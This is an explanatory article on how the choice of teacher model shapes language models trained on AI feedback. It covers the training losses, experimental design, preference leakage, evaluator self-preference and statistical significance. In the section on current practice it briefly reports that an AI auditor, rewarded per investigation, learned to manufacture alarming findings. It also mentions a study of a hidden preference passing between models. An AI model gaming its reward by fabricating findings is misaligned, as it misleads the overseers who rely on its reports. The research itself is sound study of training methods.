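# How the choice of teacher model affects the alignment of models trained on AI feedback

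## What does a teacher model do when another model is trained on AI feedback?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on preferences or scores from another language model. Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. To turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses to help with harm, developers show it example answers and then reward it for answers that a rater prefers. For the first such assistants, people did the rating and wrote many of the examples, but other models now do much of both. The model being trained is the student, and any model whose outputs are used to train it is a teacher.

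"Alignment" has a narrow meaning in most of these experiments. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) uses the word to mean getting a model to follow instructions well and safely, and measures it by how often a grader prefers the student's answers. How much the choice of teacher matters depends on where in training the teacher's outputs are used.

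### One prompt through the pipeline

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the teacher model writes replies that the student is trained to reproduce. For example, if a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old who can't sleep, the teacher might explain what doctors know about the drug and advise seeing a paediatrician first. The developer pairs the question with the reply and trains the student on thousands of such examples.

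The student can now answer questions, but not equally well each time. So the developer has it answer the melatonin question twice, with enough randomness that the replies differ. One recommends a doctor; the other suggests trying the drug for a few weeks. A judge model then receives the question, both replies and an instruction on what to prefer. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) end the judge's prompt with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=" and read off the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token. Judges, especially small ones, tend to favour a reply because of its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues run each comparison again in reverse order and average the two results. The reply with the higher average, perhaps 0.6 against 0.4, becomes the chosen answer, the other becomes the rejected one, and the student trains on that preference pair.

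The mark depends on the judge's prompt as well as on the judge. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 would judge that a permissive reply to the melatonin question broke a rule against regulated advice. The model found a violation when the prompt contained only that rule, but none when it contained the whole OpenAI Model Spec, which includes the rule. The same judge can therefore give a student model opposite feedback on the same reply. All the models tested became less consistent as the ruleset grew, though the test covered rule violations rather than choices between two replies.

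After training, an evaluator (a model or a person) grades the student. Sharma and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an evaluator model compares the student's replies to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The student's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. An evaluator supplies no training signal, but Sharma and colleagues deliberately used the same model as both judge and evaluator.

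### The losses

A loss is a number that training pushes down. For SFT it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer writer's reply, $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over it. $\theta$ is the student's adjustable weights, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the student assigns to the whole reply, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens $y_t$, each given the tokens before it. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, which avoids extremely small numbers. In an example from *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025), a nine-token sentence has a probability of about $2.84\times10^{-41}$ if all 32,000 tokens in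 the vocabulary are equally likely, while the logarithm for each token is a manageable −10.37. Every token counts equally in this loss, so the student learns the answer writer's medical caution, its phrasing and any mistakes in the same way.

Learning from the judge takes a model of preference. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ as the scores of two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, it reads

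$$p(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The left side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. To estimate the scores, developers train a reward model $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$ of its own, on the chosen answers $y_w$ and the rejected answers $y_l$:

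$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

The formula uses only differences between answers to the same prompt. The judge's labels therefore rank replies to the melatonin question against each other, but don't show whether any of them is good in absolute terms.

Reinforcement learning then moves the student towards high scores, under a restraint:

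$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the student as SFT left it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's answers have drifted from that copy and is zero when the two models agree; $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the answers it has seen, and an unrestrained student can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. The best possible student under this objective has a simple form,

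$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities add up to one. Both teaching jobs appear in this line. The answer writer shapes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the judge shapes $r$, and $\beta$ settles which of them counts for more. At $\beta=0.1$, a lead of half a point multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 148; at $\beta=1$ the same lead multiplies them by 1.6.

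Rafailov and colleagues turned that formula around, so that the score becomes a function of the student's own probabilities. $Z(x)$ cancels when two answers to one prompt meet in the Bradley-Terry model, and what remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

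Here $\Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the difference between the log-probabilities that the student and the reference model assign to an answer. No separate reward model is necessary. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, relative to the reference model. It pushes hardest on pairs where the student's current ranking contradicts the judge's label, including those that the student ranks correctly and the judge has mislabeled.

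Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works with scores for several answers at once. Its inventors at DeepSeek, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question, scored all of them with a reward model, and standardized the scores within the group:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers and $r_i$ the score of answer $i$. Training makes every token of an answer with positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and every token of an answer with negative $\hat{A}_i$ less likely, with a limit on the size of each step and a KL penalty as before. If a judge scores four replies 2, 4, 6 and 8, the scores standardize to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3, from a judge that hardly tells the replies apart, standardize to the same four numbers. Standardizing therefore removes the effect of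 a judge's overall generosity, but it also removes the difference between a strong preference and a weak one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same bias for questions that nearly all the sampled answers get right or nearly all get wrong, where the small standard deviation inflates the advantages.

The methods also differ in how long the judge is needed. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, so the judge finishes before the student's preference training begins. In GRPO, the student keeps producing new answers that need scores. A reward model can supply them, but Lee and colleagues warn that it becomes less reliable as the student's answers move away from those the reward model was trained on. Their solution is to have the judge rate each new answer directly from 1 to 10. The answer's score is the average of the ten possible ratings,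 weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. They tested this with a reinforcement learning algorithm other than GRPO.

### Where AI feedback came from

Training on AI feedback adapts an earlier method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people mark the better answer. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced some of these human judgments with a model's and introduced the name RLAIF. An assistant trained only for helpfulness answered prompts that invited harmful replies, criticized its answers against a written principle, and rewrote them. A pretrained model was fine-tuned on the rewrites and used to generate pairs of answers. Another pretrained model then picked the less harmful answer in each pair, under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers trained a reward model on these 182,831 machine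 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

Crowdworkers rated the model trained on AI feedback more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels. Part of that lead may come from a change in instructions. The crowdworkers who graded the models were told to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, whereas Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the people who gave the older labels had probably favored evasive responses. Using the judge model's probabilities as labels also worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

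Open training recipes soon took both answers and labels from commercial models. Sharma and colleagues point out that the popular SFT datasets held many answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while the preference datasets that came later held labels from the stronger GPT-4. The second stage therefore changed both the kind of training and the strength of the teacher, and either could explain a student model's improvement.

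### One teacher or several

As those recipes show, "the teacher" may be two models of different strength, and it need not be stronger than the student. Lee and colleagues used a large version of Google's PaLM 2 to judge the answers of an extra-small one. They repeated the experiment with an extra-small judge, and for helpful dialogue they used the same checkpoint as both judge and student. In each case, human raters preferred the trained student to the model it started from. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) goes further and takes its preference labels from a deliberately weak model.

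Papers use the word "teacher" for different jobs. The "teacher" in that title only judges answers, while Sharma and colleagues use the word for a model that only writes them, and call the judge the "critic". Lee and colleagues call the judge an "AI labeler", and Bai and colleagues call it a "feedback model". Two papers can therefore report opposite findings about "the teacher" without disagreeing. Below, *teacher* means any model that supplies training signal, *answer writer* means a teacher that writes answers, and *judge* means a teacher that evaluates them.

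### What AI feedback does in training now

Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes current practice as many rounds in which the student produces new answers, a reward model or a judge scores them, and an algorithm such as DPO updates the student. Developers use AI feedback partly because it is cheaper. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts one human preference label at a dollar or more in 2026 and one from a model at less than a cent. He also describes newer uses, such as having a judge score answers against a rubric, a checklist written for the individual prompt, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable solution. In on-policy distillation, another newer use, the student writes the answer and the teacher rates each token by how much more likely the teacher is than the student to produce it. Alibaba's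 Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both used forms of on-policy distillation, and some developers combine several specialist teachers or let a model teach itself with the help of hints.

Teacher models also still compare pairs of outputs. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. Rewards from a judge that compared two investigations of the same target were more robust.

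Developers still use human feedback too. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, still call RLHF the dominant method for alignment, and Lambert reports that the leading laboratories treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while a model's labels have low noise and high bias. Random errors by many people tend to cancel over a large dataset, but a single model's biases recur across its labels, so the choice of teacher model could matter a good deal.

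### The competing answers

On one view, a student trained on a teacher's answers or judgments can become at most about as good as the teacher, so a better teacher should help almost any student. The best-known support comes from Sharma and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat SFT on GPT-3.5's answers followed by training on GPT-4's judgments, for every base model they tried. GPT-4 also evaluated the results, which may have favoured students that write like GPT-4.

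Others would attribute the results to the data and the base model. In the same experiments, GPT-4's labels raised some students' win rates by more than ten percentage points but helped Llama 7B, a small early model from Meta, far less. The teacher was the same in each case, so its quality cannot explain the difference. If this view is right, a developer with a weak base model gains little by paying for a better teacher.

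The results may also depend on how well the teacher and student match, in which case no ranking of teachers would hold for all students. Lambert gives a reason to expect this. A student trained on a teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes, and the more its writing differs from the teacher's, the more often it will face situations the training did not cover. Bai and colleagues suspected something similar when they had the student write both answers in each pair, so that the reward model would learn from the kind of text it later had to score. But Sharma and colleagues got better students by including one of the answer writer's replies in every pair.

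## How can the teacher's effect be separated from everything else?

If a student that learned from GPT-4 scores higher than one that learned from a cheaper model, the teacher may be the reason. But the first student may also have started from a better base model, trained on more examples, or had its settings tuned more carefully. Researchers can use four designs to rule out such explanations, though some rule out much more than others.

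### From released models to factorial designs

The easiest approach is to compare models that different developers have already released, but this is also the weakest comparison because the base model, prompts, training method and budget all change along with the teacher. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) makes the same complaint about research on training algorithms, where each paper tests its algorithm on its own base models, datasets and benchmarks, so nobody can compare the results across papers.

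The teacher's effect is much easier to isolate when only the judge changes. For example, a researcher could take one student after SFT, have it write two answers to each of 50,000 prompts, and give the same pairs to two judges. Two copies of the student then train with DPO, one on each judge's labels. If the judges agree on 80% of the pairs, the training sets differ only in which answer is labeled as chosen in the other 10,000, so any difference between the students beyond chance must come from those labels. Isolating the judge's effect is harder with GRPO because the student's later answers depend on its earlier scores. The two judges soon score different text, and the researcher can keep only the starting student and the prompts the same.

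Swapping only the answer writer changes several things at once. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) used the same pipeline to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's lightweight o4-mini as writers of training examples for a model that proves code correct. The trained model's accuracy within 100 attempts was 39% with Sonnet's examples and 15% with o4-mini's. This is a large effect on proofs rather than alignment, and the swap can't show whether it came from the examples' correctness, length or layout. If preference training follows, a new answer writer also changes the student, and therefore the pairs it writes for the judge.

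Either swap gives the teacher's effect for one base model and one dataset. A factorial design repeats the swap under several conditions. *CAFE* (2026), a framework for testing systems built from several AI components, sets out the vocabulary: each choice under study is a factor, its options are levels, and a full factorial runs every combination of levels. Here are invented win rates for two teachers and three base models:

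| Base model | Student of teacher A | Student of teacher B | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 44 | 4 |
| Middling | 56 | 66 | 10 |
| Strong | 60 | 72 | 12 |

A factor's main effect is the change it makes on average over the levels of the other factors. In the weak and strong rows, the teacher's main effect is 8 points, the average of 4 and 12, and the base model's is 24, the average of 20 and 28. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The teacher and base model interact here, because teacher B helps the strong base model three times as much as the weak one.

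An interaction can be large enough to make the main effect misleading. Li trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on grade-school mathematics with several algorithms. SimPO, a relative of DPO, scored 15.7 points below SFT at 1.5 billion parameters and 9.4 points above it at 7 billion. On average, SFT was ahead by about 3 points, which doesn't describe the result at either size. The larger models were trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Li found little difference between LoRA and full training at 3 billion parameters, but couldn't do full training at 7 billion. If teachers and base models interact in this way, a developer can learn little about one student from a ranking of teachers on another.

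Some papers go on to report what share of the variation each factor explains. *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (2026), a study of energy use, gives the usual formula for two factors with two levels each:

$$\text{share}_j=\frac{SS_j}{SS_T},\qquad SS_j=\frac{q_j^2}{n}$$

Here $q_j$ is the sum of the results at one level of factor $j$ minus the sum at the other, $n$ is the number of results, and $SS_T$ is the sum of the results' squared distances from the overall mean. For the weak and strong rows, the teacher's $q$ is 44 + 72 − 40 − 60 = 16, which gives 64 out of an $SS_T$ of 656. The teacher's share is 10%, the base model's is 88%, and the interaction accounts for the rest.

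If the weak base model is replaced with the middling one, the same two teachers account for 82% of the variation and the base model for 17%. Little about the teachers has changed, but the base models are closer together, so they have less variation to explain. Each share therefore depends on the range of options the researcher chose. Li ranks model size (about 50 points) far above the training paradigm (about 10) and the loss function (about 1), but the sizes ran from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and a laboratory that has already settled on a 7-billion-parameter model would find no effect of size.

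A full grid, which tests every combination of factors, takes a lot of compute. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested five on-off design choices in small language models and ran a balanced half of the 32 possible combinations, twice each. That was enough to separate the single effects and pairwise interactions from one another, but not to distinguish some pairwise interactions from three-way ones. The repeat runs are needed to estimate the uncertainty in each factor's share of the variation, which *Sustainable Federated Fine-Tuning* acknowledges it cannot do with one result per combination. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) comes closest to a full grid of teachers and students. It combines checkpoints of both and estimates a separate factor for each, but it studies the transfer of a hidden preference, not alignment in general.

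### What has to stay the same

A fair swap holds six things fixed:

- the prompts, since one teacher's set may happen to cover more of the test;
- the candidate answers, since a judge with better pairs to choose from will look like a better judge;
- the number of examples, including after filtering, which can remove more of one teacher's output than another's;
- the computing power that goes into training the student;
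- the effort that goes into tuning hyperparameters, the settings of the training run such as the learning rate;
- the instructions to the judge, because, as Liao and colleagues found with the melatonin question, a longer rulebook can reverse the same judge's verdict.

Tuning is the easiest of these to get wrong, because identical settings for both teachers may suit only one of them. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama models, and found that good DPO settings did not reliably carry over from one model size or preference dataset to another. The ranking of settings could differ greatly even between neighbouring sizes. Changing the judge or answer writer produces a new preference dataset, so each arm of the experiment needs its own search for settings, with an equal budget. These searches may not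 need full training runs, since the same paper found that the first 20 to 30% of a run already gave useful information about which settings would do well.

The search also needs its own test prompts, separate from those used for the final comparison. Otherwise the arm with more attempts can get the better score by luck. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) avoids this by choosing DPO settings by win rate on held-out prompts and looking at AlpacaEval scores only afterwards.

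### When the evaluator isn't neutral

Even a perfectly controlled swap of teachers can give misleading results if one of the teachers is also the evaluator. Sharma and colleagues used the same judge, with the same prompt template, for training feedback and for evaluation, and they acknowledge that the resulting win rate measures how well a student adheres to that judge's preferences. They chose this setup to remove any mismatch between training and testing, which makes sense when comparing SFT with preference training. It would be a serious flaw when comparing judges, because one student would have been trained on the same preferences used to score it.

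A second model can do the grading instead. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) trained ranking models on one judge's labels and graded them with another judge. A small model trained on a larger teacher's output scored 0.771 on a standard measure of ranking quality, while the teacher scored 0.577. The paper attributes this gap to the teacher having learned quirks of the training judge, which did not raise its score with an independent judge. The separation is only partial because, as the paper acknowledges, the two model families involved, Yi-1.5 and Llama 3, probably share training data and therefore some assumptions.

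Evaluators may also prefer their own writing. This self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may actually be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared each model's verdicts with those of three separate "gold" judges, and found that answer style and the evaluator's post-training data both influence the bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that poor judgment can also be mistaken for self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem is also bad at telling which answer is right, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by guessing. They took cases where the evaluator's own answer was the worse one, replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model, and counted as self-preference only the extra probability that the evaluator gave to its own. Across four earlier studies, this control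 removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On AlpacaEval, measured self-preference fell from 37.6% to 4.9% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 43.5% to 22.9% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. So the bias is smaller than the earlier work suggested, but for some evaluators it is still large enough to decide a close comparison.

Being told who wrote an answer can also affect how a model rates it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), models rated selections instead of free text, which removes most cues of style. Self-preference vanished when the models weren't told who had made each selection. It returned when a label described a selection as the evaluator's own, whether or not that was true. Removing names from the answers is therefore an easy precaution, though it leaves cues of style in place.

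Answer length introduces a different kind of bias. If evaluators reward longer answers, a wordy teacher will produce students that score well because their answers are long. AlpacaEval 2.0, a later version of the benchmark that Sharma and colleagues used, greatly reduces the effect of length. Whether to correct for length depends on the question. Students learn wordiness from their teacher, so it is part of the teacher's effect on their behaviour, but few people would call it an improvement in alignment. It is therefore sensible to report the win rate with and without the correction, along with the average answer length.

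### Preference leakage

Separating the judge from the evaluator doesn't help if the evaluator is related to the answer writer. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this problem preference leakage and define it as an inflated score that a student gets because the model that wrote its training data is related to the model that grades it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S_{J}(y\mid x)\,\big|\,G\sim J\big]\;>\;\mathbb{E}\big[S_{J'}(y\mid x)\,\big|\,G\not\sim J'\big]$$

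$S$ is the score for the student's answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $G$ is the answer writer, $J$ is an evaluator related to $G$, and $J'$ is an equally capable evaluator unrelated to $G$. $J$ and $G$ are related if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or if both belong to one family, such as different versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three teachers then compared the students on 500 questions from the benchmark Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0. Li and colleagues started from the pretrained versions of Mistral and Qwen so that answers from other models wouldn't interfere.

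The choice of evaluator can reverse which student ranks higher. On AlpacaEval, a Mistral student of GPT-4o beat a Mistral student of Gemini by 55.1% to 44.9% when GPT-4o was the evaluator, but lost by 36.8% to 63.2% when Gemini was.

Li and colleagues turn such results into a preference leakage score. With $w_{ij}$ as the win rate of writer $i$'s student according to evaluator $j$,

$$\text{PLS}=\frac12\left(\frac{w_{ii}-a_i}{a_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-a_j}{a_j}\right),\qquad a_i=\frac{w_{ii}+w_{ij}}{2}$$

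and $a_j$ defined likewise. Each student's win rate from its own teacher is compared with the average from both evaluators. For GPT-4o's student the average is 45.95%, and its own teacher's figure lies 19.9% above that. For Gemini's student the excess is 16.9%, so the score is 18.4%. These are relative percentages, not points of win rate.

The score was high for GPT-4o with Gemini (23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students, averaged over the benchmarks) and for Llama with Gemini (16.4% and 21.9%). For GPT-4o with Llama it was about zero. The effect is therefore common but depends on the pair. It also weakens as the relation becomes more distant, as the results for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini show:

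| Relation between answer writer and evaluator | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the evaluator's answers, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the evaluator's answers, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

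Much of the leakage seems to come from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralize their style before grading, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing the format had nearly the same effect. The evaluators could hardly recognize their own students' answers when asked, yet a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was 82.4% accurate. Leakage was generally greater for smaller students and for those trained on a larger share of answers from the related teacher.

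The score also depended on the training method, falling from 23.6% to 5.2% when the related model only judged pairs for DPO and wrote none of the answers. At least for this pair of models, then, it is riskier to evaluate students with the model that wrote their training answers than with one that only judged them. This strengthens the suspicion that GPT-4, which Sharma and colleagues used as evaluator, favoured the students that had imitated its answers.

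The score treats every disagreement in the expected direction as leakage, and it can't show which evaluator is wrong. To find out, Li and colleagues asked three people to compare answers to 100 of the questions. Measured against these human labels, Gemini favoured its student most and Llama least.

More recent models may be less prone to leakage. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) trained two small students on data Claude wrote for a dental hygiene coach and graded them with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Leakage should have raised Claude's grades relative to GPT's as the amount of Claude's data grew, but no measure showed this in both students. The test would miss any bias that had already reached full strength at 1,000 examples, the smallest amount tested, and dental hygiene coaching leaves less room for style than open-ended chat. The result therefore gives reason to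 doubt how general the effect is, but doesn't refute it.

### How large a gap is more than chance?

A win rate on 805 prompts is an estimate from a sample. If a student wins a proportion $p$ of $n$ comparisons, the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{805}}\approx 0.0176$$

or 1.76 points for a win rate near 50%. Sharma and colleagues print standard errors of this size, from 1.60 to 1.76, next to some of their results. A comparison of two teachers involves two students, and both scores are uncertain. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{1.76^2+1.76^2}\approx2.5$ points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to each side, so a gap of less than about 5 points could easily be chance.

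Grading both students on the same prompts allows a sharper test. Some prompts are easy for both students and some are hard for both, and this shared difficulty cancels when the researcher subtracts the scores prompt by prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two students' scores over the prompts. With $\rho=0.5$, the standard error of the difference drops from 2.5 points to 1.76, and a gap of 3.5 points is enough. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and arrived at a rule of thumb that fits this case: on many benchmarks, the paired difference has about the same standard error as a single model's score. Wang also found that the randomness in a model's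 answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging their scores is therefore worth the cost.

Benchmarks of the usual size are small for comparing students trained by different teachers. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks that compare every model with one fixed opponent, as AlpacaEval does. Only prompts on which two students get different verdicts against that opponent help distinguish them. If one student comes out ahead on 55% of these prompts, a one-sided statistical test needs 617 of them to detect the difference 80% of the time, which requires between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts in total. The choice of opponent affected the final ranking about as much as the choice of evaluator did, and the worst opponents were those that nearly always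 win or nearly always lose.

All these error bars treat the two trained students as fixed, but retraining a student on the same data with a new random seed produces a slightly different model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) distinguishes the noise caused by the random starting point from the noise caused by the order of the training data. Either can be larger than the error from sampling prompts. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe, changing only the seed, and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points.

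Suppose that repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, close to the 2.3 that Li measured for DPO on mathematics problems. With one run per teacher, training noise alone gives the difference a standard error of 2.8 points. Combining this with the paired standard error of 1.76 gives 3.3, which raises the gap needed from 3.5 points to 6.5. Five runs per teacher lower it to a little over 4. Adding prompts can't lower it that far, because it only makes the measurement of the same two students more precise.

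Li's experiments also show that when many candidates are compared, one can easily lead by luck. One of the 19 variants of DPO beat the original by 4.1 points over five runs each. That difference would pass the usual significance test on its own, but it failed once Li corrected for the number of comparisons. A study that tries a dozen teachers and reports the best one needs the same correction. It also needs to check that different random seeds produce different runs, because Li found that a software fault had made supposedly different runs identical, with zero spread.

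### What did the study measure as alignment?

Besides the usual win rate for following instructions, a study can measure harmlessness (for example, whether the student refuses to help with an attack), truthfulness (whether it repeats common misconceptions) or behaviour under pressure (whether it keeps to a correct answer when the user insists on a wrong one). A teacher can improve one of these and damage another. A student that refuses everything is harmless but loses nearly every comparison of helpfulness. A teacher with a confident, detailed style may raise the win rate and lower truthfulness if the evaluator can't check the details. A student trained only on single questions, like the prompts Sharma and colleagues used, has not been trained to keep to a correct answer over ten turns of argument.

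Li's results show how badly one measure can predict another, even within mathematics. Five training methods differed by 19.3 points on grade-school problems similar to the training data. On competition problems, the same trained models differed by 0.54 points, and the correlation between the two rankings was zero. Harmlessness and instruction-following have less in common than two kinds of mathematics problem, so there is little reason to expect a ranking of teachers on one to hold for the other.

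A win rate also gives little weight to rare but severe failures. Sharma and colleagues point out in a footnote that a single terrible answer can ruin a model's average reward but counts as only one loss in a win rate. If a student gave dangerous advice on 8 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and lost all 8 comparisons, its win rate would fall by at most one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

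## Does a stronger judge produce a better-aligned student?

In most experiments that change only the judge, a stronger judge improves the student slightly or by too little to measure. The effect is larger when the weaker judge's accuracy is close to chance, when its errors are all in the same direction, or when the student finds answers that the judge overrates. Some papers use "stronger" to mean a larger model, while others use it to mean a judge that agrees with people more often. Larger judges usually do agree with people more often, but training a small judge on human labels can raise its agreement without making it larger.

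### A larger judge from the same family

Lee and colleagues ran an early test that changed only the judge's size. They trained an extra-small version of PaLM 2 to summarize Reddit posts, with either the large PaLM 2 or an extra-small PaLM 2 labeling the training pairs. They trained a reward model on each set of labels and used it to train a student. People compared each student's summaries with those of the SFT model both students had started from. They preferred the large judge's student 71% of the time and the extra-small judge's student 68% of the time. The difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), and after adjusting for summary length, both students scored 59%.

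The large model agreed with people on 78.0% of the pairs and the extra-small one on 62.7%, where guessing would score 50%. When the two summaries swapped places in the prompt, the extra-small model chose the same position 56% of the time, compared with 18% for the large one. Despite the 15-point gap in the judges' agreement with people, the students' win rates differed by at most 3 points.

One likely reason is that a reward model averages over thousands of labels. Suppose a judge picks the better answer with probability $q$ on every pair, and its errors are random. The Bradley-Terry model then fits the labels best when

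$$r(x,y_{\text{better}})-r(x,y_{\text{worse}})=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

This difference is 1.27 for a judge that is right 78% of the time and 0.52 for one that is right 62.7% of the time. Both numbers are positive, so with enough pairs either judge leads to a reward model that ranks the answers correctly, although smaller score differences can slow the student's training. The measured accuracies partly fit this account. On held-out human labels, the reward model trained on the large judge's labels was 74.2% accurate and the one trained on the smaller judge's labels was 66.4%. That gap is 8 points, compared with 15 between the judges, although the comparison is rough because the judges and reward models were tested on different pairs. Averaging over both orders of the answers probably helped too. If a judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, its choices largely cancel, and the resulting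 label of nearly 50/50 has little effect on the reward model.

Whether the judge scored the student directly or through a reward model had a clearer effect than the judge's size. With the extra-small judge, the student's summaries beat the SFT model's 68% of the time when a reward model was used and 74% of the time with direct scoring, or 59% and 65% after adjusting for length. On helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues used one checkpoint as both the judge and the starting student. People preferred the trained student to the starting checkpoint 66% of the time, which Lee and colleagues call strict self-improvement. The large judge reached 63% on the same task through a reward model. A judge can therefore improve a student without being stronger than the student, presumably because rating an answer is easier than writing a good one.

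The harmless dialogue experiment compared the large judge with human labelers. Human raters found 64% of the SFT model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for a student trained on human labels and 88% for a student trained on the judge's labels. However, the reward model trained on the judge's labels matched held-out human labels slightly less often than the one trained on human labels (69.7% against 72.1%). The experiment didn't include a smaller judge, so it shows that an AI judge's labels can produce a more harmless student than human labels, but not how strong the judge has to be.

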